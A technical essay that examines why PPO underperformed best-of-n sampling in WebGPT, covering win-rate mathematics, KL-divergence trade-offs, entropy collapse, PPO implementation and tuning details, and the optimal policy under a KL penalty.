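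| Bai and colleagues | Helpful conversation | PPO, with a regularly updated reward model | 64 | Crowdworkers | PPO about as good or better, by a rough comparison across different set-ups |
| Menick and colleagues (GopherCite) | Answering questions with quotations | A2C | 64 (16 for A2C on ELI5) | Screened crowdworkers | One A2C answer lost to best-of-n; mixed results when both used best-of-n |
| Glaese and colleagues (Sparrow) | Conversation with web search | A2C | 8 | Paid raters | A2C with two attempts lost to best-of-8; A2C with best-of-8 did best on the main tests |

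PPO clearly lost in only one of the three PPO projects, WebGPT. The summarisation result is a tie with no published data, and Anthropic's is a tie or a win from an informal comparison, so neither shows that PPO was the better method. The DeepMind results suggest that best-of-n's advantage over reinforcement-learning models that get fewer attempts isn't specific to PPO.

All three systems that showed this pattern searched the web, and the other two projects did not. That fits the idea that best-of-n gains from seeing more sources. But the projects also differed in their algorithms, starting models, reward models and values of n. No team varied these one at a time while comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n, so none of the five studies can show why PPO lost in WebGPT.

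## Did best-of-n win because it tries many answers?

The simplest of the four reasons Nakano and colleagues give is that best-of-64 gets 64 attempts at each question, while PPO gets one. PPO also tries many answers, but during training and on other questions. Those attempts affect its answer to a new question only through the weights.

"Trying many answers" can mean search or exploration. Best-of-n searches when it responds to a question, by writing several answers and keeping the best, and it doesn't train the policy. Exploration happens during training. PPO needs the policy to write varied answers because the policy can learn only from answers it has written, but PPO's training tends to make those answers less varied.

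### What 64 attempts are worth

If we draw 65 answers from the supervised model, set one aside at random and give the other 64 to best-of-n, best-of-n loses only when the reward model scores the set-aside answer highest, which happens one time in 65. In general, the reward model ranks the best of n above a fresh sample with probability n/(n + 1), which is 80% for n = 4, 94% for n = 16 and 98.5% for n = 64. Beirami and colleagues use the same argument and prove that ties can only lower this figure. If a model has only two equally likely answers, for example, best-of-n's win rate cannot exceed 75%, counting ties as half a win. Ties should be rare among paragraph-long answers.

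People preferred WebGPT's best-of-64 answers to the supervised model's only 68% of the time, but this could happen even with a perfect reward model. A ranking counts the narrowest win as a full win, while the chance that a person will agree depends on the margin. Suppose the supervised model's scores on a question follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.33. The best of 64 answers then scores about 0.77 points above the average, which the reward model's formula converts to about a 68% chance that people will prefer it. So the 98.5% win rate by ranking is compatible with the 68% human preference rate if most answers to a question are about equally good.

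Under the same assumption, the best of four answers would score about 0.34 points above the average. PPO gained 0.32 on the same scale, so by this rough measure, its training helped about as much as picking the best of four answers to each question. Going from four answers to 64 would add another 0.43 points, but would require generating and scoring 16 times as many answers.

Best-of-64 may have improved answers more than using the same compute on a larger model would have. A model 64 times larger would use roughly as much compute per question, ignoring scoring. If WebGPT's scaling trend of 0.09 points per doubling held, that model would gain 0.54 points, compared with the 0.75 that best-of-64 gained in human comparisons. The trend is noisy, and this estimate extends it well beyond the models the team trained. But Nakano and colleagues also found that some best-of-n sampling was generally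 an efficient use of compute, provided n wasn't too large. They chose n = 4, 16 and 64 for their three model sizes because those combinations lay on the estimated efficient frontier.

### Many answers or many web pages?

On a task like summarisation, a model that writes one answer could in principle match best-of-n. Best-of-n gives every possible summary of a post some probability, and a large enough network could learn to reproduce those probabilities.

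Browsing is different, because the policy has to choose a page before reading it. If two search results look equally promising and only one contains a good explanation, training on other questions won't teach the policy which one to open. Best-of-64 can open both in different attempts and choose the better answer afterwards. If a single session has a 5% chance of finding a particularly useful page, 64 independent sessions have a 96% chance of finding it at least once.

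A PPO policy could get some of this benefit within one session by opening a page, going back and trying another. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) distinguishes parallel scaling, which draws many separate outputs, from serial scaling, which uses one much longer output. WebGPT's limit of 100 browsing actions left room for some serial search, but PPO would have had to learn from a single score at the end when a second page was worth opening.

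WebGPT reports that writing explained slightly more of the variation in scores than browsing did, which hints at how much the extra pages mattered. If writing and browsing each account for half the variance between attempts at the same question, and their effects are independent, then making best-of-64 write all its answers from one session's quotes would reduce the standard deviation to √0.5, or 71%, of its former size. The gain would shrink in proportion, from 0.75 points to 0.53, and people would prefer the chosen answer about 63% of the time, still more than PPO's 58%.

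These assumptions are crude. For example, the variation the team measured may include differences between questions. Still, the extra websites probably don't explain all of best-of-n's lead.

### The best win rate for a given KL divergence

Best-of-n also chooses its answers efficiently. In *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) asked which policy wins most often against the supervised model at a given KL divergence from it.

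Let u again be the share of the supervised model's probability that lies at or below a given answer's score. When ties are negligible, an answer with u = 0.9 outranks a fresh sample 90% of the time, so a policy's win rate is simply its average u. The policy with the highest average u at a fixed KL divergence multiplies each answer's original probability by a constant times e^(cu), where a larger c allows a larger divergence. Best-of-n multiplies it by n·u^(n−1) instead. The two curves have different shapes but give almost the same win rates, as Gui and colleagues' formulas show:

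| n | KL divergence (nats) | Best-of-n win rate | Highest possible win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% | 67.6% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.12% | 94.13% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.46% | 98.46% |

So at 3.2 nats, even a perfectly trained PPO policy could only have tied with best-of-64 in the reward model's rankings. Best-of-n reaches that level just by sampling and sorting, while PPO has to find a good policy through thousands of noisy updates. To beat best-of-64, PPO would have to move farther from the supervised model, where the reward model's scores are less trustworthy.

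This result doesn't make best-of-n the best policy by every standard. PPO optimizes the average score, so an answer that wins by three points counts for more than one that wins by a fraction of a point. Under a KL penalty of weight β, the optimal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), up to a constant, where r is the answer's score. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) plots an example in which best-of-n comes close to the best trade-off between average score and KL divergence only at around n = 50. Most of WebGPT's comparisons between the methods used fewer samples than that, but its headline result did not.

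A more serious limit is that the result concerns the reward model's opinion of the answers. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, studied what happens to true quality when the reward model is imperfect. Ignoring constant factors, they bound best-of-n's shortfall against a good target policy by

$$\frac{R_{\max}\, C \log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$$

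Here N is the number of samples and R_max is the largest possible reward. C measures how much more likely the target policy's answers are under that policy than under the supervised model, and ε is the reward model's typical error on the supervised model's answers. A larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer, so the first term shrinks as N grows. It is also more likely to contain a bad answer with a mistakenly high score, so the second term grows. Even with the best choice of N, the guaranteed shortfall shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), while the best possible method's shrinks in proportion to ε.

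Huang and colleagues saw both effects in experiments with Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, on school mathematics problems. They generated 8,192 answers per problem. Accuracy was 5.6% lower than with single samples when they used the weakest of four reward models to pick the answer, and 13.1% higher when they used the strongest. Their own, more cautious selection method avoided the loss with the weakest reward model but did no better than best-of-n with the strongest.

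Sriraman and Block reply that average true reward is the wrong measure when people supply only comparisons. (Block worked on both papers.) They prove that, judged by win rate, best-of-n with a well-chosen N is as good as any method that samples and scores answers, up to a logarithmic factor. Too large an N can still do harm, and in their bound the possible harm grows with the product of N and the share of answer pairs that the reward model puts in the wrong order.

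The evidence that n = 64 was not too large in WebGPT comes from the human comparisons, not from this theory. A win rate can't fall by more than 1, so even ignoring constants and the logarithm, that bound is informative at n = 64 only if the reward model misorders fewer than one pair in 64. WebGPT's reward model was probably not that accurate, because the people whose judgements it was trained on agreed with one another 73% of the time.

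### Putting the gain into the weights

Gui and colleagues call the comparison between best-of-n and trained models "not fully fair", because best-of-n needs n samples for every answer. WebGPT didn't report the fairer test against rejection-sampling fine-tuning, but later projects ran similar tests.

AlpacaFarm, a Stanford project from 2023, compared several ways of learning from preferences on general instructions. It used language models to imitate human judges, which made experiments cheap, and then repeated the main experiments with human feedback. PPO, best-of-n and expert iteration (here, rejection-sampling fine-tuning) all used a reward model.

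PPO did best. According to Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM, 2023), people preferred the PPO model's answers to those of OpenAI's Davinci003 55% of the time, up from 44% before PPO. So a PPO model that answered once beat best-of-n, which had many attempts. Expert iteration levelled off early, perhaps because it couldn't raise the reward model's score very far.

AlpacaFarm is the clearest counterexample to the idea that extra attempts always win. Its model had no web pages to search, so best-of-n had no advantage from hindsight. It also used a different starting model and reward model than WebGPT, and either difference could have helped PPO.

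Meta's Llama 2 team used both rejection-sampling fine-tuning and PPO in 2023 and said they differ in breadth and depth. Rejection sampling has more breadth because it considers many answers to each prompt, while the team's PPO generated only one. The depth comes from PPO, where each batch of answers is drawn from a policy that previous updates have already improved. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning draws a whole dataset from one fixed policy before training on it. The team repeated this sampling and fine-tuning several times, which reduced the difference between the methods, and in the later rounds applied PPO to the fine-tuned model.

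Repeated rounds of training can greatly reduce sampling. If a model could learn to imitate best-of-4 perfectly, the best of four answers from the new model would have the same distribution as best-of-16 from the original. A third round would reach best-of-64, and at four samples per round, it would take 12 samples per prompt instead of 64. Repeated rounds also help with answers that the original model rarely writes. An answer with a probability of one in 10,000 has less than a 1% chance of appearing among 64 samples, but several rounds of training could make it common.

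In practice, imitation gave Gui and colleagues only a marginal improvement over the starting model. They drew eight answers per prompt from Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, and fine-tuned it on the best ones, for both summarisation and short conversations. The method is sound given unlimited data, but it discards seven of every eight answers and gives the model no examples of what to avoid.

Their alternative, BoNBoN, also uses the worst of the eight answers. For each prompt it compares how much training has raised the probability of the best answer with how much it has raised that of the worst. For a true best-of-n policy, the average gap in log-probability is

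$$(n-1)\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n-1}\right)$$

which is about 18 nats for n = 8. BoNBoN trains the model towards that gap. It keeps some ordinary fine-tuning on the best answers too, because otherwise the model can widen the gap by making both answers less likely, and in practice it drifts towards very long answers. In one set of examples, the BoNBoN model beat the starting model about 85% of the time, close to the 88.9% that best-of-8 itself can reach. The reward model that had picked the best and worst answers for training also judged these contests, so the figures say nothing about human preference. Gui and colleagues also didn't compare BoNBoN with PPO.

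Google DeepMind pursued the same goal with reinforcement learning. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy to match the best-of-n distribution so that users get the benefits of best-of-n from a single sample.

Theory doesn't settle whether choosing among a model's answers or training it on good ones is better in general. *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn* (Seamus, Raman and colleagues) compares the two on the simplified task of generating strings of bits. If the model can represent the right solution, fine-tuning on good answers learns faster when answers are long. If it can't, which method does better depends on the kind of failure.

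AlpacaFarm and BoNBoN both suggest that one round of plain fine-tuning on best-of-n's choices captures only part of best-of-n's gain. If Nakano and colleagues had compared PPO with a WebGPT model fine-tuned this way, PPO might well have won. Best-of-64's lead is therefore weak evidence that PPO was a bad training method. Much of that lead may have been hard for any training method of the time to build into the model's weights, and the part that came from reading more web pages may have been impossible to build in.

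### Why training reduces exploration

PPO can't learn from a good answer until the policy produces one. WebGPT's version of PPO scored 16 answers per browsing session. If the policy used some better style of answer 5% of the time, there would be a 56% chance that at least one of the 16 used it. If training had made other styles more common and pushed this one down to 0.1%, the chance would be below 2%. PPO might then go through many sessions without an example of the better style to learn from.

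Learning also slows because the remaining answers resemble one another. They get similar scores, which leaves little difference for the algorithm to reinforce.

Entropy measures this loss of variety. It is the average of −log π over the policy's choices, and it reaches zero when the policy always makes the same choice. For a small update that multiplies each token's probability by e^(ηA), where A is the token's advantage and η the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, the change in entropy is approximately

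$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(\log \pi, A)$$

Entropy falls when the more likely tokens also tend to have higher advantages. This is often the case for a fine-tuned language model, because it already gives high probability to sensible words. Rewarding a good answer mostly makes likely words more likely. For example, if a choice between two words goes from 90–10 to 99–1, its entropy drops from 0.33 nats to 0.06.

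Most of the detailed measurements come from 2025 and 2026, when researchers were training models to solve problems with checkable answers. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes work by Cui and colleagues that uses this link between advantages and probabilities to control entropy. They found that the traditional remedy of adding a fixed-weight term to keep entropy up doesn't prevent the collapse. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites a finding that raising the sampling temperature only delays the collapse, because entropy keeps falling during training.

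*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces entropy collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages, and reports that changing their weight in the loss controls entropy and improves performance. It also reports that models with a more severe collapse were less well calibrated, meaning that their confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right.

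*UloRL* (2025) tests the narrower explanation that the damage comes from continuing to train on tokens the model has already mastered. The experiment excluded tokens in correct answers from training when the model already gave them a probability above a high threshold. Entropy gradually fell in all three models tested under ordinary training, but rose when the mastered tokens were excluded. This is strong evidence that success needn't destroy variety, and that how the algorithm rewards success matters.

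These results make Nakano and colleagues' concern about exploration plausible, but they can't show how much limited exploration hurt WebGPT. The newer models were trained on right-or-wrong rewards, often with algorithms other than PPO. WebGPT also had a KL penalty, which pulls the policy back towards the more varied supervised model. The problem isn't specific to PPO, since the covariance formula doesn't include a critic or clipping.

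### Using best-of-n after reinforcement learning

A loss of variety could cancel PPO's gain once best-of-n is applied, as the earlier WebGPT example showed. When answers are either right or wrong, it could also reverse which model is better. Suppose one model solves each of ten problems 30% of the time, while another always solves five of them and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the second model is better, solving 50% on average against 30%. But with 16 attempts and a judge who recognises correct answers, the first model solves nearly all ten problems, while the second still solves five.

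Researchers call the second kind of measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) tracks pass@32 and entropy during training, and attributes the collapse partly to the choice of training problems and partly to treating every token alike. Its remedy accounts for how much a model's answers to a problem differ in meaning as well as wording.

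A loss of variety doesn't necessarily explain why PPO added so little to best-of-n in WebGPT. Best-of-64 had already captured most of the easy gains, so PPO's contribution would have been hard to detect even without an unusual loss of variety. If PPO had changed the 175B model in exactly the way that imitating best-of-4 would, which gives about the right gain for single answers, best-of-64 from that model would be the same as best-of-256 from the supervised model. With the normal distribution used earlier, this adds only about 0.16 points to ordinary best-of-64, so people would prefer the combination about 54% of the time. That is about two standard errors from an even split with 500 comparisons, and too small to distinguish from noise with 100.

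Nakano and colleagues suggested changing the reinforcement learning objective to optimise best-of-n performance directly. The policy would generate n answers and receive the highest of their scores as its reward, rather than the average. In the gradient, each answer's baseline can be the highest score among the other answers, because that score doesn't depend on the answer itself. The best answer then gets a weight equal to its lead over the runner-up, and every other answer gets a weight of zero. Mediocre answers that beat the average are no longer reinforced, which removes one reason for the policy to settle on a safe style.

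For problems with right and wrong answers, the equivalent goal is to maximise pass@k, which equals 1 − (1 − p)^k if each attempt succeeds with probability p. Its slope is k(1 − p)^(k−1). With k = 16, a small increase in p raises pass@k about 7.4 times as much as it raises the ordinary objective when p is 5%, but barely raises it when p is 50%. Training therefore concentrates on problems the model rarely solves. It does little to make the model reliable on those it solves about half the time, which is what a user who gets only one answer would want.

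Huang and colleagues point to two projects from 2024, by Chow and colleagues and by Balashankar and colleagues, that train models for use with best-of-n. They warn that best-of-n can itself be a poor way to use an imperfect reward model, so it would be better to design the training and the selection method together.

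## Was PPO badly tuned or badly implemented?

Once a team has a supervised model and a reward model, best-of-n only requires choosing n and a sampling temperature. PPO also needs a learning rate, a clipping range, a KL penalty, a critic with its own settings, and many smaller choices that appear only in the code. Poor tuning can ruin PPO's results but has little effect on best-of-n, so careless work would bias a comparison in favour of best-of-n. Nakano and colleagues listed PPO's need for tuning among the possible reasons for WebGPT's result.

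### How the WebGPT team tuned PPO

In an appendix, Nakano and colleagues write that most PPO settings didn't require tuning. The setting that usually mattered most was the learning rate, or step size, of Adam, the algorithm that uses gradients to update the model's weights. The learning rate controls how large those updates are.

This counts against the idea that PPO had a dozen sensitive settings that the team got wrong. But the paper doesn't list the values they tried. If they varied a setting and saw no effect, tuning it further would probably have helped little. If they kept a default because it seemed to work, they may have missed a better value.

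PPO's step size was 0.004 times the pretraining step size at all three model sizes. The table gives the resulting step sizes and the points at which training was stopped.

| | 760M | 13B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO step size | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| PPO iterations | 19 | 30 | 18 |
| KL divergence per attempt at stopping (nats) | 10.5 | 6.8 | about 12 |
| Reward model weights used by PPO | Unaveraged | Unaveraged | Averaged |

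The 13B model trained for the most iterations but changed the least. The shared multiplier may have suited it poorly. PPO was probably also at a disadvantage at the two smaller sizes because it was tuned less.

The last row of the table comes from a bug. A model's weights fluctuate from one training step to the next, so the team averaged each reward model's weights with a decay of 0.99 per step, which mostly covers the last 100 or so steps. The smaller reward models trained for only about 250 steps (16,000 comparisons in batches of 64), so averaging could have made a real difference. Best-of-n used the averaged weights at every size, but PPO mistakenly used the unaveraged ones at 760M and 13B, so it probably learned from a noisier score. The bug made the comparison less fair to PPO at those two sizes, but it can't explain the gap between PPO's 58% and best-of-64's 68%, which are both 175B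 results.

The team used few human evaluations to tune PPO, which could have hurt its results at every model size. They mostly chose PPO's settings and stopping points by the reward model's score within a limit on KL divergence. Human judges compared only a couple of these limits, and only at 175B. The team would therefore have missed any setting that produced better answers with slightly lower scores. Best-of-n was less exposed to this problem because it had few settings to choose.

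### Why PPO is sensitive to small choices

Published descriptions of PPO leave out many choices that affect its results. OpenAI also refactored its official code several times, and ICLR Blog Track's *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022) warns that the versions could produce results different from the original paper's.

*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect of implementation choices by comparing PPO with its predecessor, TRPO, which directly limits the KL divergence between one policy and the next. The standard PPO code contained nine features that the 2017 PPO paper barely described or left out. For example, the code rescaled rewards, clipped the critic's predictions, initialised the networks in a particular way and could gradually lower the learning rate.

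Engstrom's team trained PPO with all 16 combinations of these four features on two simulated walking tasks, using five random seeds and searching for the best learning rate each time. Reward scaling, initialisation and the falling learning rate all had a significant effect, and PPO reached its highest rewards only with them. The team then removed the extra features from PPO and added them to TRPO. Each figure below is an average over at least 80 trained agents.

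| Average reward | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the standard code | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without the extra features | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with the extra features | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO with extra features but no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

PPO lost 15–17% of its reward without the extra features. It no longer beat TRPO on Walker2d, and its lead on Hopper shrank to 5%. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that these features produced most of PPO's improvement over TRPO. On Humanoid, TRPO with the features beat PPO by 28%, but the comparison favored TRPO because the researchers searched for its best combination of features, while PPO used the standard ones.

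The experiment also helps explain why the learning rate matters so much. When PPO starts on a new batch, every probability ratio is exactly 1, so clipping has no effect on the first gradient step, and the learning rate and the gradient alone determine its size. If that step moves a token's ratio past the limit in the favoured direction, clipping doesn't pull the ratio back. In Engstrom's runs, the largest ratios consistently exceeded the limit.

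A small learning rate can provide much of the benefit of clipping. In the 2017 paper, Schulman and colleagues found that removing clipping badly hurt performance. In Engstrom's experiments, PPO without clipping matched ordinary PPO on Humanoid and fell 13% short on Walker2d, but its tuned learning rates were five to eight times lower. So an experimenter who removed clipping without retuning the learning rate could greatly overestimate how much clipping helps.

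In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues at Google ran a much larger study, training more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robotics tasks to test over 50 design choices. When they picked every setting at random, the agents learned little or nothing, so they varied related settings in groups and kept the rest at values known to work.

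Some of the effects would have been hard to guess. Giving the policy's last layer smaller initial weights improved performance on Humanoid by 66%. Normalising the critic's targets was crucial on two tasks but significantly hurt performance on a third. Clipping the critic's predictions, as the standard code did, made results worse. Other details, including advantage normalisation, hardly mattered.

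The study also found that PPO's clipped objective was the best of those tested on four tasks and close to the best on the fifth, and that a learning rate of 0.0003 worked well on all five. The main difficulty with PPO may therefore be finding a good configuration, after which it may be easy to run.

These numbers don't apply directly to language models. A policy that starts as a competent supervised model doesn't need special initial weights, and text doesn't need the rescaling that joint angles and speeds do. But RLHF has its own implementation details that can be done wrong.

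### Details that matter for language models

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduced Stiennon's summarisation project with openly available models and listed 25 details of the data, models and training. Its lead author, Shengyi Huang, had also worked on the 37-details post and on an earlier reproduction, Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023). The two reproductions explain how each detail works but measured the effects of only a few.

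One detail is how the code handles the end of a summary. A reward model produces a number at every token, but its training uses only the number at the token that marks the end of the text. The numbers at other tokens are meaningless, and in the trained models they were almost always negative. A summary without an end marker therefore has no valid score. Huang and colleagues handled this the way they believe OpenAI did. The policy writes a fixed number of tokens, and the code cuts the text at the first end marker or, if there is none, gives the summary a score of −1.

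Trouble can start even earlier if programmers use the end marker to pad short texts to a standard length, which is a common shortcut. Training code normally ignores padding, so it also ignores the real end markers, and the model doesn't learn to stop. Huang's team used a separate padding token, and their final models always learned to end their summaries. The team didn't train a version with the shortcut for comparison.

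The score of −1 penalizes unfinished summaries only if finished ones usually score higher, which depends on where the team sets the reward model's zero. Stiennon's team and Huang's team both shifted the scores so that human-written summaries averaged 0, but this may not be enough. In two of Huang's team's examples, summaries by the 1B supervised model scored −3.4 and −4.0 on the 6.9B reward model, so leaving either one unfinished would have earned a better score. The policies did learn to finish, so this can't have been a lasting problem.

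The spread of the scores also determines how strongly a given KL penalty acts. OpenAI's 2019 RLHF code adjusted both the average and the spread, but a single adjustment can't correct differences between tasks. *Stabilizing RLHF Through Advantage Model and Selective Rehearsal* (Peng, Song and colleagues, 2023) reports that its reward model scored programming answers and ordinary answers on noticeably different scales. It warns that a policy may then copy the style of the higher-scoring task into the other, even after normalisation. This was probably less of a problem for WebGPT, because 90% of its PPO questions came from one dataset.

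Whitening is a related adjustment during training. The code subtracts the batch average from the advantages and divides by their standard deviation, which keeps updates about the same size even when rewards grow or shrink. Huang's team whitened advantages in the standard way but didn't test training without this step. They did test whitening the rewards as well, which rescales them but keeps their average. The resulting summaries were shorter and won less often. Among summaries of similar length, the two versions did about equally well, so the lower win rate was probably due to length.

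Whitening advantages may also cancel some of the critic's early errors. The critic starts as a copy of the reward model, whose predictions in the middle of an answer are meaningless. In one example from the paper, the values were around −5 for the first few tokens, and the finished summary scored 0.65. A critic that started with those values would make almost every token look far better than expected. Subtracting the average advantage removes the part of this error that all tokens share, and training gradually corrects the rest. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work by Noukhovitch's group for the claim that starting from the reward model gives better early updates, but they didn't compare it with other starting points. The 2019 code instead initialized the critic's output layer to zero.

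The best-measured detail is a difference between two versions of Adam. Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square, plus a small constant ε that prevents division by zero. PyTorch and TensorFlow, two widely used machine learning libraries, add ε at different points in the calculation. At step t, PyTorch's ε has the same effect as a TensorFlow ε of

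$$\varepsilon\sqrt{1-\beta_2^{\,t}}$$

where β₂ controls how quickly the average of squared gradients forgets old values. With the usual β₂ of 0.999, the effective ε at the first step is about 32 times smaller in PyTorch. Weights with very small gradients therefore get larger early updates.

Hugging Face compared PyTorch's and TensorFlow's versions of Adam by training with each on the same recorded answers from OpenAI's 2019 code. After two passes, PyTorch's version had moved the policy about six times as far as TensorFlow's by an estimate of KL divergence, and clipping affected 2.0% of tokens instead of 0.46%. One token had become 1.8 times as likely with PyTorch's version, while the largest increase with TensorFlow's was 1.2 times. The differences almost vanished when the team rewrote the calculation in PyTorch to match TensorFlow's.

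The two versions of Adam performed about equally well with the small GPT-2 model, but with the much larger GPT-2 XL, PyTorch's version caused big jumps in KL divergence, up to 17.5 nats in one run. Andrychowicz and colleagues had found that Adam's ε made no difference for simulated robots, so advice from one domain can fail in another. These results show that two teams could copy the same published settings and get quite different updates, though they don't show that WebGPT had an Adam problem.

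The other two reported problems concern token probabilities. If a policy samples at a temperature of 0.7 but the code calculates probabilities as if the temperature were 1, the probability ratios and KL penalties apply to a different policy from the one that generated the answers. In an informal test, Hugging Face found that KL divergence then rose too fast and performance got worse. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so the same token gets a different probability each time the code calculates it. This causes a similar error, and both teams turned dropout off.

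### Twelve runs with one learning rate

The 2023 project matched OpenAI's learning curves on simple tasks such as writing with positive sentiment, but its summarisation training was slow and brittle. The 2024 project succeeded on Stiennon's version of the summarisation task. In the latter, Huang and colleagues trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using four random seeds for each. They used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ for supervised training, the reward model and PPO at every size, and didn't search for a better one. For PPO, this was a fifth of the rate Stiennon's team had used for a similarly small model and a little under half their rate for the larger one.

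GPT-3.5 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. Larger models won more often, and the best 6.9B model won nearly 80% of the time. The two larger sizes also beat the 1.3B PPO model that OpenAI had released. GPT-3.5 may favour longer summaries, and the PPO models wrote longer ones, but they also beat supervised models when the summaries were of similar length.

Two of the four 1B runs failed badly. Their KL divergences reached about 50 and 85 nats, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human ones less than 20% of the time. One of these models ran long strings of words together without spaces. Yet both runs earned more reward than the successful ones, even after the KL penalty. PPO was maximising its objective, so a better optimiser wouldn't have helped. A lower learning rate or an earlier stop might have kept the policy away from such summaries, but the underlying problem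 was that the reward model scored them too highly.

PPO doesn't always need a large hyperparameter search. With the implementation details right, one learning rate worked in all eight runs at the two larger model sizes. But a team that did only one run at 1B would have had an even chance of concluding that PPO was useless. The study didn't include best-of-n, so it doesn't show whether a careful PPO implementation would have beaten it.

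### Should the critic share the policy's weights?

Stiennon and colleagues directly tested a design choice from OpenAI's 2019 system, which had used one network for both the policy and the critic, with separate outputs. Sharing a network saves memory, but every correction to the critic also changes weights the policy uses to generate text. At the start of training, when the critic's errors are large, those corrections can damage what the policy learned in pretraining.

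Stiennon's team measured the advantage of separate networks by the reward model's score, not by human judgements, and reported it only in a chart. Separate networks also let the team start the critic from the reward model, so part of the gain may have come from better starting weights. In Andrychowicz's study, separate networks also did better on four of the five robotics tasks.

WebGPT used separate networks, which avoided this problem. The paper attributes the choice to simplicity and describes sharing as still worth exploring.

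### How much could better tuning have helped?

In WebGPT, PPO would have had to raise its gain over the supervised model from 0.32 to 0.75 in log-odds to match best-of-64. None of these experiments shows how much a better PPO configuration could improve human preference ratings, so the size of any tuning effect is a matter of judgement.

Some of the gap plausibly came from tuning. Stiennon's team tried at least seven learning rates for their supervised and reward models, and between three and ten random seeds for the reward models. They chose PPO's learning rates after "small amounts of experimentation" and a rough extrapolation between model sizes. PPO still worked well for them, but they seem to have tuned it least thoroughly, even though it was probably the most sensitive part of the system. A PPO run took too much compute to repeat many times. Similar doubts apply to later comparisons,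 including the one by Ahmadian and colleagues, whose PPO baseline was weak.

Bad tuning also may not explain the whole gap. GopherCite showed a similar pattern with a different algorithm at a different company. Both teams could have tuned reinforcement learning badly, but best-of-64's extra attempts and extra web pages explain both results even if neither did.

Nakano and colleagues don't report how the 175B PPO model's answers and the best-of-64 answers compared on the reward model that both methods used. That comparison would have shown whether PPO was worse at optimising the reward, which better settings might have fixed. Without it, we can't tell exactly how much of the gap was due to poor tuning, but tuning is more likely to have contributed modestly than not at all.

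### What would be a fair tuning budget?

Comparing PPO and best-of-n at the same total computation, including the computation used to answer users, is more useful than giving them the same number of trial configurations. Best-of-n has few settings to tune, so an equal number of trials wouldn't make the comparison fair.

Suppose a team tries 20 PPO configurations on the summarisation task and trains each on a million summaries, the number Stiennon's team used. If training on a summary takes three times as much computation as writing it, the whole search takes as much as writing 80 million summaries. Best-of-64 writes 63 more summaries per post than PPO does, so it would use that much extra computation after about 1.3 million posts. Twenty runs would be a modest amount of computation for a popular product, but a research prototype that answers a few thousand questions might not save enough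 to make up for even one run.

Andrychowicz's results also reflect a budget of roughly 20 trials. For each value of a setting, the study reported the 95th-percentile score, which is about what a team could expect from its best run after trying 20 random configurations of the related settings. Reporting results at several budgets would be better still, since this would show whether PPO's scores had leveled off or were still rising with more trials.

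Human judgement may limit tuning more than computation does. Testing 20 configurations with 500 comparisons each would require 10,000 comparisons, nearly half as many as WebGPT collected in total. At the project's ten minutes per comparison, that would take almost 1,700 hours. The top configuration would also look better than it was. Even if all 20 were equally good, chance alone would put the best score about four percentage points above the average, half of PPO's measured lead over the supervised model.

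A faster plan would use the reward model to narrow the 20 configurations to three, have human judges choose among those, and test the winner against best-of-64 with new comparisons. With 500 comparisons for each of the three finalists and 500 for the last test, this would take about 330 hours. The team should also train the chosen configuration with several seeds and report all of them, since a single run could fail, as some of Huang's did at 1B. The first round is the weak point because the reward model could score PPO's answers wrongly and eliminate the best configuration before the human judges see its answers.

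## Did the KL penalty hold PPO back?

PPO's KL penalty subtracts reward as the policy moves away from the supervised model. If the penalty's weight, β, is too high, the policy can hardly improve, and if it is too low, the policy drifts towards answers that the reward model scores wrongly. In WebGPT, β probably mattered less than the decision about when to stop training. It is more puzzling that PPO had moved so far from the supervised model by the time training stopped, given how little it had gained.

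### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a prompt x, the goal of training is to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}})$$

This problem has an exact solution. Define a new policy by multiplying each answer's probability under the supervised model by e^(r/β), then dividing by a constant Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to 1:

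$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y|x)/π_SFT(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Substituting this for r in the objective cancels the supervised model's probabilities and leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy being trained. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so π\* maximises the penalised reward. Maximising that reward therefore means moving the policy towards π\*.

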